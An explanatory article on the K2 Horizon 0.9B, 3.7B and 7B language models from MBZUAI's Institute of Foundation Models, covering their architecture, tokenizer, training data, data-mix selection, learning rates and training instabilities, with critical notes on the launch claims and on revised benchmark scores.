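# K2 Horizon's small language models: 0.9B, 3.7B and 7B parameters

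## The release and the terms needed to follow it

K2 Horizon is a family of six large language models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a research laboratory at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. IFM released them on 3 September 2026. A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The K2 Horizon models range from about 0.9 billion to about 375 billion parameters. IFM built the three smallest, with about 0.9, 3.7 and 7 billion parameters (0.9B, 3.7B and 7B), for phones, laptops and other consumer hardware.

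IFM was founded in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to MBZUAI's launch statement (2026). Its founder, Eric Xing, is also president of MBZUAI. K2 Horizon succeeds K2-V2, a single model that IFM's K2 Team presented as "360-open" in *K2-V2* (2025) in December 2025. The phrase refers to LLM360, a related initiative. According to Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026), LLM360 publishes models together with their training code, data and intermediate versions.

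K2 Horizon extends that practice to six models at once. An "open-weight" release includes only the weights (another word for the parameters), but IFM also promised the intermediate versions, logs, code and training data. Xing told Reuters that the goal was "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like" (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, Reuters report in The Express Tribune, 2026). Some of the material came late, and Cornelißen found the training data still missing on 4 September. In November the K2 Team published a long technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), which lists 21.6 terabytes of data and is the main source on how the models work. The models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

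| Model | Design | Parameters at work on each token | Setting IFM has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | Dense | All | Phones and other devices with little memory |
| 3.7B | Dense | All | Local assistants and coding tools on consumer hardware |
| 7B | Dense | All | Local assistants and coding tools on consumer hardware |
| 32B | Dense | All | Assistants that an organisation hosts itself |
| 36B-A4B | Mixture of experts | About 4 billion | Assistants that an organisation hosts itself |
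| 375B-A23B | Mixture of experts | About 23 billion | Servers with several graphics processors |

All three small models are dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in every step of the computation. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, so it can hold many parameters but use few of them at a time.

The K2 Team trained the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models on the same 22 trillion tokens of text with the same recipe. The 0.9B model has a different vocabulary, less training text and a different final training stage.

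### How the models read and write

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The 3.7B and 7B models share a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens with the larger models. The 0.9B model has a vocabulary of about 64,000, which saves parameters but means the same paragraph takes more tokens.

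All six models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the whole process for the next token.

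The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Instructions, documents, tool results and the model's own output must all fit inside it. The 3.7B and 7B have a window of 524,288 tokens (512K), the same as the 375B. The 0.9B's window is 131,072 tokens (128K), according to its model card, IFM's *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*. A model card is the page of results and instructions that accompanies a model's files.

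Long texts take up memory because of how attention works. In every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token. The key is something like a label that later tokens can match against, and the value is the content they take in when they do. Keys and values for earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them each round. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token, and on very long texts it can need more memory than the weights.

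The K2 Horizon models write out intermediate steps before answering. This reasoning output can be very long, and the serving software can return it separately from the answer. In the model card *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, IFM advises users of the 7B to request high reasoning effort every time and to leave room for at least 32,768 output tokens, because an answer fails if its reasoning is cut off. IFM used high effort for all the scores it reports. For some contest mathematics, the K2 Team let the 3.7B and 7B produce up to 500,000 tokens per attempt, which would take far longer than most people would wait on a phone.

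In an agentic task, a model works towards a goal over many turns. It issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action. The harness is the software that connects the model to the tools and sets the limits. Scores depend on the harness as well as the model, because a model that gets the format a harness requires wrong can lose turns to rejected commands even when it has interpreted the task correctly.

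### Training stages and checkpoints

Before training, the model's parameters hold no knowledge. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token in passages about 8,000 tokens long, and training adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The passages include web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. This stage takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge.

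Mid-training continues the same task on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text. The K2 Team gradually lengthens the passages, which gives the models their long context windows. It also adds records of agents performing tasks.

Post-training then shapes how the model acts and answers. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned good scores more likely. For the small models, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning separately for different subjects and then combined the results. The 3.7B and 7B models next went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked demonstrations. The 0.9B model instead learned from several specialised teacher models.

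A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. The model people download is a checkpoint, usually the last. A developer can train further and replace it with a new checkpoint under the same name, as IFM did with at least some of the small models.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Nine benchmarks account for most of the comparisons between the small K2 Horizon models and rival models.

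| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Solve problems from a US mathematics competition for secondary-school students | The final whole number is right |
| HMMT | Solve problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament | The final answer is right |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions with four options each | The right option; guessing earns about 25% |
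| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Answer expert-level questions from many fields, here 2,158 text-only ones without tools | The answer matches the reference |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Write programs for 1,055 contest-style coding problems | The program passes the tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair 500 reported faults in real software projects | The repaired project passes the tests |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete 89 tasks in a live command-line session, such as recovering a damaged database | The end result passes the tests |
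| BFCL v4 (Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard) | Choose the right software functions and call them with the right inputs | The calls are correct, with a weighted average over categories |
| τ³-Banking | Handle customer-service cases at a bank with the help of tools | The case ends as it should |

The last four test some form of tool use, and SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking are fully agentic. The 0.9B's results also include HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming exercises. The 3.7B and 7B results also include SciCode, which tests scientific programming, and AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents.

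Because the software picks tokens partly at random, a model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. To account for this, the K2 Team repeated tests where it could, with 32 attempts at each AIME problem for the 3.7B and 7B, four at each LiveCodeBench problem and three at each Terminal-Bench task. It ran each HLE question only once. A gap of about a point between two models means little on most of these tests, and even less on HMMT, whose February 2026 set has only 33 problems.

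### From the September launch to the November report

MBZUAI launched the three small models with the claim that they were "setting new state of the art at their respective scales", and made a separate claim for each:

- The 0.9B is "the industry's best-performing model of its size in mathematics, reasoning and tool use".
- The 3.7B has reasoning that is "the industry's best under 4B" and that matches or exceeds many larger models.
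- The 7B is the industry's best-performing model under 10 billion parameters, with strong software engineering and deep research capability.

The statement also described the 0.9B as a model for watches and the 7B as one for phones. It gave no scores, but it quoted Hector Liu, director of IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory, as saying that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way".

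The scores were on the model cards. IFM compared the 7B mainly with three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba, Gemma 4-12B from Google and Granite 4.2-8B from IBM. It compared the 0.9B with Qwen3.5-0.8B and a 1B model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, and included Qwen3.5-2B as a larger reference.

Some of the 7B's scores then changed. An early version of its card and the technical report give these figures, in per cent:

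| Benchmark | 7B, early model card | 7B, technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.1 | 44.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| SciCode | 31.6 | 33.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.6 | 72.4 |
| HLE | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| τ³-Banking | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| AA-LCR | 68.0 | 68.0 |

The K2 Team gives a reason for two of these rows. The Terminal-Bench and HLE scores of both the 3.7B and the 7B come from later checkpoints, made after a short extra round of training to reduce looping, the tendency of a small model to repeat itself until its output budget runs out. The team's note does not mention HMMT, SciCode or SWE-bench Verified, which also rose. Those scores could have risen because the team tested a newer checkpoint or because it reran the old one. Either way, the technical report's results for each of these two models come from more than one set of weights.

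The release date of the newer checkpoints is less clear. LLM Reference, a website that collects model data, lists the higher 7B scores in *K2 Horizon 7B* (2026) as observed on 12 October 2026, and gives the same date for the 3.7B's scores in *K2 Horizon 3.7B* (2026). The scores were therefore probably public by mid-October, about a month before the technical report, but the weights may not have been available yet. The 0.9B shows no sign of a similar update, because its scores are identical on all seven benchmarks that appear in both its early card and the technical report.

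Repeating a measurement on the 7B requires knowing which checkpoint was used. Downloading the model without specifying a revision gives the checkpoint IFM currently treats as the default, and IFM recommends naming an exact revision when reproducibility matters.

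## Architecture and what the size names count

All three small models are conventional dense transformers. The K2 Team took the 3.7B's number of layers, width and attention layout from Qwen3-4B, and the 7B's from Qwen3-8B. Alibaba released both Qwen models in 2025.

| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| Hidden width (numbers in each token's list) | 1,536 | 2,560 | 4,096 |
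| Query heads | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Key-value (KV) heads | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Head dimension | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Feed-forward width | 5,120 | 10,240 | 12,288 |
| Normalization groups | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 64,256 | 250,624 | 250,624 |
| Context window (tokens) | 131,072 | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Backbone parameters | 0.881B | 3.775B | 6.946B |
| Input and output tables | 0.197B | 1.283B | 2.053B |
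| Total parameters | 1.078B | 5.058B | 8.999B |

The 3.7B differs from Qwen3-4B in the width of its feed-forward networks, which is 10,240 rather than the 9,728 in Qwen's configuration file. The K2 models also have their own vocabulary. The K2 Team does not say which model, if any, it based the 0.9B on. The 0.9B has 28 layers, as do Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and its width is halfway between theirs, which *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) gives as 1,024 and 2,048. None of the three small models uses the 36B-A4B's new way of computing attention values.

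### Attention heads

Attention runs in several heads at once. In each head, the model compares the current token's query, a short list of numbers, with the keys of earlier tokens. In the original transformer, every query head has its own keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie et al., 2023) introduced grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. The K2 models have 32 query heads and eight KV heads, so four query heads share each set, and the KV cache is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be.

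All three models encode each token's position by rotating the queries and keys by angles that depend on it, a method called rotary positional embedding (RoPE). For the 0.9B, the *K2-Horizon-0.9B* guide from vLLM, a program for serving models, recommends a setting called YaRN that rescales these positions from 8,192 tokens to the full 131,072. The guide's alternative command omits YaRN and limits the model to 8,192 tokens.

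### Counting the parameters

The backbone count follows from the dimensions in the table. In each layer of the 7B, the queries need a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, because 32 heads of 128 numbers each make 4,096. Another matrix of the same size turns the combined output of the heads back into the token's list. Keys and values need only 4,096 × 1,024 weights each, since they have eight heads. The feed-forward network, a SwiGLU, has three matrices of 4,096 × 12,288 weights. Two of them each widen the token's list to 12,288 numbers. The model passes one result through a smooth function and multiplies it by the other, and the third matrix narrows the product back to 4,096. Each layer therefore has 41.9 million weights for attention and 151.0 million for the feed-forward network, and the 36 layers together have 6.946 billion.

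This count leaves out two tables. The input table, or embedding, holds one list of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's list there when it reads the token. The output table holds another list for every token, which the model uses at the end to score each candidate for the next position. Each table therefore has as many weights as the vocabulary times the width:

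total = backbone + 2 × vocabulary × width

For the 7B, this gives 6.946 billion + 2 × 250,624 × 4,096 = 8.999 billion. The same calculation gives 5.058 billion for the 3.7B and 1.078 billion for the 0.9B. vLLM lists the models at these larger sizes, and the 7B's 18-gigabyte download fits nine billion weights of two bytes each.

The size names count only the backbone's parameters, so they understate how many weights a user has to store. The 7B has the same main dimensions as Qwen3-8B but holds more weights than that model's total of 8.19 billion. The 3.7B holds about a billion more than Qwen3-4B. MBZUAI's launch claim that the 3.7B has the best reasoning "under 4B" depends on counting only the backbone, because the full model has about 5 billion weights.

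Other developers don't follow a single rule in naming model sizes either. By the K2 Team's count, Qwen3.5-9B has a backbone of 7.4 billion parameters, about half a billion more than the 7B's, although the names suggest a gap of two billion. Qwen3.5-4B has a backbone of 3.9 billion. With a vocabulary of 248,320 and a width of 2,560, it needs at least another 0.64 billion for a single embedding table, so "4B" is close to the size of the backbone alone. The 0.9B is clearly larger than Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a backbone of 0.88 billion parameters against 0.60 billion.

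Memory use depends on the total parameter count. The number of weights used to generate each token lies between the two counts, because the model uses the whole output table but reads only one row of the input table, which adds almost no computation. For the 7B, this number is about 8 billion.

### Why the 0.9B has a smaller vocabulary

If the 0.9B used the family's 250,624-token vocabulary, its two tables would hold 2 × 250,624 × 1,536 weights, or 0.77 billion. The model would then have 1.65 billion parameters, almost half of them outside the backbone. Its actual vocabulary of 64,256 tokens reduces the tables to 0.197 billion weights.

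The tables take up a smaller share of the weights as models grow. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the tables' overhead as negligible above 100 billion parameters. The full vocabulary accounts for 25% of the weights in K2 Horizon's 3.7B model but 0.8% in the 375B.

Another way to save the space is to tie the tables, using one for both input and output. Mistral does this in its 3B model to keep the tables from dominating the parameter count, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists tied tables for Qwen3-4B too. Tying would have saved 0.64 billion weights in the 3.7B and 1.03 billion in the 7B. The K2 Team kept the tables separate in all six models, and its description of the architecture gives no reason.

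A smaller vocabulary also makes each step faster on a device that serves one user. In *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026) timed the output step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, on an A100 graphics processor handling one text at a time. It took 0.203 milliseconds with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and 0.068 milliseconds with 65,536. The rest of their small 12-layer model took 0.667 milliseconds. They recommend a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens for on-device use.

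They also trained three larger models, with 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters, that differed only in vocabulary. The model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens predicted text best, though by less than 1%. The one with 262,144 did slightly worse, despite having 0.8 billion more parameters, all of them in its tables. These results only weakly support the K2 Team's choice of 64,256, because each model was trained on about 164 million tokens. That is far too few to show what a large vocabulary might contribute after the trillions of tokens used to train the 0.9B.

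A small vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so the model takes more steps to write it and fits less of it in the context window. The K2 Team allowed for this in mid-training by giving the 0.9B model passages of 40K tokens, compared with 32K for the larger models, so that the same documents would still fit. If the 0.9B's tokenizer did produce 25% more tokens, as this allowance provides for, its window of 131,072 tokens would hold as much text as about 105,000 of the 7B's tokens.

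At that rate, most of the gain in speed would also disappear. To generate a token, the 0.9B reads its backbone and output table, about 0.98 billion weights. With the large vocabulary it would read 1.27 billion. The small vocabulary saves 23% per token, but if a text needs 25% more tokens, the saving over the whole text falls to about 3%. English probably needs fewer extra tokens than that. In Mittal and colleagues' measurements on English web text, enlarging the vocabulary from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens raised the average length of a token from 4.00 to 5.19 characters, or 30%, and the step from 64,256 to the large vocabulary covers only part of that range.

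Arabic may lose more from a smaller vocabulary. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, a 2025 paper on building an Arabic model, found that a larger vocabulary helped Arabic more than the other kinds of text it measured. As the vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the average number of tokens per Arabic word fell from 1.37 to 1.10. It also found that using fewer tokens per word does not necessarily make a model better at its tasks.

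### The tokenizer

The K2 Team trained its tokenizers from scratch with byte-level byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Every byte stays in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer can represent any text, including scripts and symbols absent from its training data.

What ends up as a single token depends on the text used for this training. The K2 Team used about 25.2 gigabytes:

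- 9.9 gigabytes of English
- 5.9 gigabytes of Arabic, nearly a quarter of the total, to represent it more compactly than general-purpose tokenizers do
- 4.2 gigabytes of code and structured text
- about 5 gigabytes in 16 other languages, among them Hindi, French, Bengali and Chinese

The first version of the tokenizer used more tokens for Python and for JSON, a common data format, than the tokenizers of other open models. The team then raised the share of both. Agents write a lot of JSON when they call tools, so this saves tokens in tasks that fill a context window.

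The tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits before any merging, so a seven-digit number becomes three groups. Without this rule, merging could turn some long numbers that were frequent in the training text into single tokens and split similar numbers at irregular places.

The last 256 entries in each vocabulary are reserved for special tokens. Fifty mark things such as a gap in code that the model should fill, and the other 206 are spare. The technical report often calls the larger vocabulary "256K", but it has exactly 250,624 entries.

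### Grouped RMSNorm

The one unusual component in the 3.7B and 7B is the normalization. A transformer rescales each token's list of numbers before processing it further, so that values do not swell or shrink as they pass through dozens of layers. Most current models use root mean square normalization (RMSNorm), which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) as a cheaper form of an earlier method. For a list x of d numbers, it computes

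v = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

and divides every number by v. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Models usually multiply the results by learned scaling factors afterwards, which the K2 Team leaves out of its formulas for simplicity.

After the division, a typical number has a size of about 1, but a single one can be much larger. The sum of squares is at least as large as any one of its terms, so v is larger than |x_j|/√d for every j, and y_j = x_j/v lies between −√d and √d. It comes close to that limit when one number is far larger than all the others together. The limit rises with the model's width, from 39 for the 0.9B to 51 for a model as wide as the 3.7B and 64 for one as wide as the 7B. The K2 Team argues that such large values can make the training of wide models unstable in extreme cases.

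Grouped RMSNorm divides the list into k equal groups and normalizes each separately. Each group has d/k numbers, so the same argument gives a limit of √(d/k).

- The 7B has four groups of 1,024 numbers, which lowers the limit from 64 to 32.
- The 3.7B has two groups of 1,280, which lowers it from about 51 to 36.
- The 0.9B has one group, so it uses ordinary RMSNorm.

Grouping also limits an outlier's effect to its own quarter of the list. Suppose one number in the 7B's list is 100 and the other 4,095 are all 1. Ordinary RMSNorm turns the 100 into about 54 and each of the others into about 0.54. With four groups, the 100 becomes about 30 and the other numbers in its group become about 0.30, but the numbers in the other three groups stay at 1. But the model loses some information, because every group comes out at the same overall size even if one started out much larger than the others.

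These limits apply before the learned scaling factors, which can make values larger again. The limits are therefore a reason to expect steadier training, but they do not guarantee it.

The K2 Team writes that grouping "substantially improves training stability across a wide range of model scales", but gives little evidence from training. Neither that passage nor the team's account of the training runs compares the same model with and without grouping. Comparing the runs with each other cannot settle whether grouping helps, because they differ in size and other settings as well as in the number of groups. The 7B, with four groups, trained much less stably than the 3.7B, with two, but the 32B, also with four, trained stably.

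Before K2 Horizon, *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) defined a "Group RMSnorm" that also normalizes equal parts of a list separately, as a way of simulating a smaller model inside a larger one. The K2 Team's contribution is to use the operation for stability in full-scale training. The code is public, so other researchers could run the missing comparison on a small model.

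## Pre-training and mid-training

The K2 Team pre-trained the 3.7B and 7B models on 21.92 trillion tokens each and the 0.9B model on 5.03 trillion. Mid-training added another 1.9 trillion tokens for the two larger models and 0.6 trillion for the 0.9B. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data are synthetic, meaning other language models generated them. Most of the rest comes from the web and from public source code.

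### Web text

The team scored 7.75 billion web documents (6.75 trillion tokens) with three existing quality classifiers. It converted each score to a 20-step scale and kept the highest of the three, so a high rating from one classifier was enough to put a document in the top tier, which held 980 billion tokens.

Top-tier documents with more than 300 words received up to five extra questions about the text itself, such as how often a letter occurs or which words appear exactly three times. A program computed the answers, so this exercise needed no language model.

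The team also used public collections, after removing documents that overlapped with benchmark questions. Some of these collections are largely synthetic. About three quarters of the data the team kept from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC web collections consists of rephrasings, translations and question-answer pairs that Nvidia generated from web pages. Multilingual text makes up roughly 7% of the mix and covers 17 languages, of which French and Arabic have by far the most text available.

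### Synthetic data

Web pages rarely spell out how someone worked through a problem, and the team wanted the synthetic data to fill that gap. It relied on two open-weight models as teachers: GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba. These are the largest sets they produced:

| Data | Teacher | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to maths problems, with reasoning | Qwen3-32B | 800 billion |
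| Solutions to maths problems, with reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 424 billion |
| Study guides based on the Qwen3 solutions | GPT-OSS | 566 billion |
| Dialogues based on the Qwen3 solutions | GPT-OSS | 1.5 trillion |
| Programming tasks, with reasoning and solution | GPT-OSS-120B | 761 billion |
| Programming tasks, with solution only | GPT-OSS-120B | 790 billion |
| Texts based on retrieved documents | GPT-OSS-120B | 3.18 trillion |

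The maths data starts from about 250 million problems, over 80% of which came from computer-generated templates. The teacher models wrote out their reasoning and an answer for each problem, and the team discarded any attempt that did not finish within 15,500 tokens. Most of the problems with the longest reasoning involved checking whether a large number was prime or finding its prime factors, though the team had expected them to be the hardest problems. These prime-number problems were 4% of the total but accounted for 59% of the unfinished Qwen3 attempts and 70% of the unfinished GPT-OSS attempts.

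A smaller set of 8.1 million tutoring dialogues shows how a solver responds to feedback. One copy of GPT-OSS-120B played a student who saw only the problem, and another played a teacher who also had the reference answer but could not reveal it. In roughly 50–80% of the dialogues, the teacher accepted the student's first attempt. Reducing the teacher's reasoning produced more back-and-forth, but the team did not check whether this was because the student made more mistakes or because the teacher rejected correct work.

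The team had no large collection of programming problems to start from, so it had GPT-OSS-120B write 259 million tasks and then write solutions to them. Because a language model asked repeatedly for a new problem tends to produce similar ones, each request combined one of 1,304 known algorithms and data structures with a random snippet of real code and random settings, such as difficulty, field of application and how precisely to state the task. The algorithms and settings alone allow 66 billion combinations.

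The largest set has 1.1 billion texts on subjects from the web. The team built a search index of 994 million documents and collected about 6 million questions. For each question, it retrieved the eight best-matching documents and asked GPT-OSS-120B to write a text of a given kind from them, such as a legal memorandum, a project plan or an argument from first principles. Unlike the maths data, these texts do not include the teacher's reasoning.

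The team checked for repetition by measuring how well large samples of these texts compressed, since repetitive text compresses better. An early version without search or varied settings was too repetitive. In the final version, compression rose with sample size at nearly the same rate as in natural text.

### Training on unchecked solutions

The team removed only defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as unfinished answers and endless repetition. It did not check most of the maths solutions against reference answers or run the generated code.

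It argues that in pre-training, every token in a document is a separate training example, with the preceding text as the question and the token as the right answer. If a solution contains "2 + 2 = 5", only the 5 is wrong. Discarding a solution because its final answer is wrong can therefore lose thousands of tokens of valid steps and notation. It would also make the data less varied, because most of the discarded solutions would come from difficult problems.

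The argument is weakest where it treats errors as ordinary noise. Random errors do limited harm because they differ between documents while the correct answer stays the same, but a teacher model's errors can be systematic. GPT-OSS wrote about nine tenths of the tokens in the table above. If it usually gets a certain kind of problem wrong in the same way, the wrong answer will be the most common one in the training data, and the student model will learn it. Errors also spread within a document because later steps build on earlier ones. A step that follows correctly from the previous line can still train the model to continue confidently from a false premise.

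In its account of the pre-training data, the K2 Team does not report a direct comparison of models that differ only in whether their training solutions were checked, nor does it estimate how many of the solutions are wrong. It points to the models' strong maths scores, which are good evidence that unchecked data can work but do not show that it works better than checked data. The team did check one small set of 44 billion tokens, in which GPT-OSS had to follow rules such as a word limit or a required keyword. Simple programs could test those rules, and the team kept only the responses that passed.

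### Choosing the mix

The team had more data than it could use in equal measure, so it compared three candidate mixes. These are their shares of training tokens, in per cent:

| Kind of data | Web-heavy | Maths-heavy | Instruction-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 36.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| Source code | 13.4 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Synthetic programming data | 11.6 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Maths reasoning | 12.7 | 23.9 | 20.0 |
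| Instructions and conversations | 4.1 | 8.6 | 13.1 |
| Texts based on retrieved documents | 16.4 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Multilingual text | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Training a full-size model on each mix would have taken too much compute, so the team predicted the large models' scores in two stages. It did not use the usual shortcut of training small models and picking the mix that scores best, because it suspected that the best mix for a small model might not be the best for a large one.

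For the first stage, the team trained 33 small models on each mix, with 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 59 billion tokens. It then measured each model's validation loss on several kinds of text. This loss is lower when a model better predicts text it was not trained on. The team fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, and used them to estimate the losses of models with 3.6, 7.0 and 31.2 billion parameters after 20 trillion tokens.

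The second stage turned losses into benchmark scores. The team had earlier test runs of models with up to 7 billion parameters, for which it knew both. For each of 13 benchmarks, it fitted a linear formula to these runs and then applied it to the estimated losses. The average scores came out as follows:

| Mix | 1.5B, measured | 3.6B, predicted | 7.0B, predicted | 31.2B, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
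| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Instruction-heavy | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The instruction-heavy mix was clearly best in the real 1.5B runs, leading at every point the team tested. But the predictions put it last at all three larger sizes. The maths-heavy mix came close to the web-heavy one, with 53.1 at 7.0B. The team followed the predictions and chose the web-heavy mix, then moved about four percentage points from web text to maths and multilingual data for the final version.

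The team attributes the reversal to model size. It says instruction and maths data help a small model quickly but soon stop adding much, while a larger model can keep learning from varied web data. But the predicted gap between the two mixes is a little over two points at both 3.6B and 31.2B. If size were the main cause, the gap should grow with size. The predictions also assume 20 trillion tokens of training, so longer training may explain the reversal at least as well.

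The reversal may also come partly from the method. The 20 trillion tokens are about 340 times the most that any of the 33 small models was trained on, and small errors in a fitted formula can grow when it is extrapolated that far. The team does not report what its method predicts for the 1.5B runs, which would have been an easy check, and it did not train a large model on the losing mix. Even if the predictions are right, adjusting the mix brought smaller gains than new and varied data, according to the team.

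The K2 Team gives the final mix for the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models, and a separate one for the 375B, but none for the 0.9B. IFM's model card does not list one either. The team's experiments do not show which mix would have suited the 0.9B, because it is smaller than the 1.5B models that did best on the instruction-heavy mix but probably trained for much longer than they did.

### Learning rates and checkpoint averaging

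The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly. In small experiments, the team found that the best rate fell with the square root of the number of backbone parameters, N:

best learning rate ∝ N^(−1/2)

Under this rule, a model four times as large should use half the learning rate. The 3.7B used a rate of 0.0004, and the 7B has 1.84 times as many backbone parameters, so the rule gives 0.000295 for the 7B. The team used 0.0003 for that model.

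| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training tokens | 5.03 trillion | 21.92 trillion | 21.92 trillion |
| Steps | 600,000 | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Tokens per step | 8.4 million | 19.9 million | 19.9 million |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| Rate after warm-up | Falls to 10% of peak | Constant | Constant |
| Tokens per backbone parameter | 5,700 | 5,800 | 3,200 |
| Approximate computation (operations) | 2.7 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²³ | 9.1 × 10²³ |

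In all three runs, the learning rate rose to its peak over the first 3,000 steps. The 0.9B's rate then fell along a cosine curve, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. This schedule is common because smaller updates late in training let the parameters settle.

The 3.7B and 7B models kept their peak learning rate to the end of pre-training. At a constant rate, the parameters keep jumping around a good solution without settling on it, so the team averaged four checkpoints of each model, taken 4,000 steps apart over the last 12,000 steps. Averaging partly cancels these jumps, which has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. Mid-training started from the averaged models.

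The optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This is called weight decay, and it makes the influence of earlier training fade. The team expressed the speed of fading as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = 1/(ηλT)

Here η is the peak learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and T is the number of steps. For the 7B, τ is 1/(0.0003 × 0.06 × 1,100,000), or about 5% of the run. For the 3.7B, it is just under 4%. The team made τ inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter.

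### Why small models train for so long

The last row of the table uses the standard approximation that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

With N as the number of backbone parameters, the formula leaves out the computation for the output table and for comparing tokens with one another in attention. If attention covers all 8,192 tokens of each passage, these add about a third to the 7B's figure and nearly two thirds to the 0.9B's. The formula still gives a fair idea of how the models' training computation compares. The 7B took about 34 times as much as the 0.9B, and about two fifths as much as the 375B, which uses only 23.6 billion backbone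 parameters for each token and trained on fewer tokens.

By a common rule of thumb, a fixed amount of computation produces the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter. The small K2 Horizon models used 160 to 290 times that many tokens per parameter. By the same rule, the computation used to train the 7B would have produced the best model at about 87 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens.

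Such a model would probably predict text better, but its weights would take up about 174 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than an ordinary laptop can hold. The rule accounts only for the compute used in training, which happens once, and not for the memory and time a larger model needs every time someone runs it. For a model that has to fit on a phone or laptop, it makes sense to keep training well past the point where a larger model would have used the training compute more efficiently.

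### Loss spikes and rollbacks

The loss usually falls smoothly during training but occasionally jumps. Most of these spikes pass within a few steps. If one does not, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint and train again from there, which discards the steps in between. The team calls a return of more than 250 steps a rollback.

To compare the runs, the K2 Team counted a spike whenever the loss exceeded its recent median by more than five times its usual fluctuation.

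| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes on the path to the final model | 65 | 225 | 403 |
| Spikes in discarded training | 2 | 1 | 106 |
| Share of all spikes in the first 40% of the run | 91% | 46% | 43% |
| Rollbacks | 3 | 1 | 43 |
| Deepest rollback, in steps | 6,005 | 453 | 22,124 |

Training the 7B model took 43 rollbacks, while the 3.7B model needed only one. The largest of the 7B's rollbacks discarded about 440 billion tokens of training. Estimating computation as 6 × parameters × tokens, the discarded training used more than two thirds as much computation as the entire pre-training of the 0.9B model.

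The team gives no reason for the 7B's trouble. Bad passages in the data alone cannot explain it, because the 32B trained on the same batches in the same order and needed only 13 rollbacks. The learning rate is not an obvious cause either, since it follows the same rule as the other models' rates.

Nearly all of the 0.9B model's spikes came early, and its learning rate was the only one that fell during pre-training. The team thinks the constant learning rate is probably why spikes continued throughout the other runs. That would be a drawback of the constant schedule, although the 3.7B model also used it and needed hardly any rollbacks.

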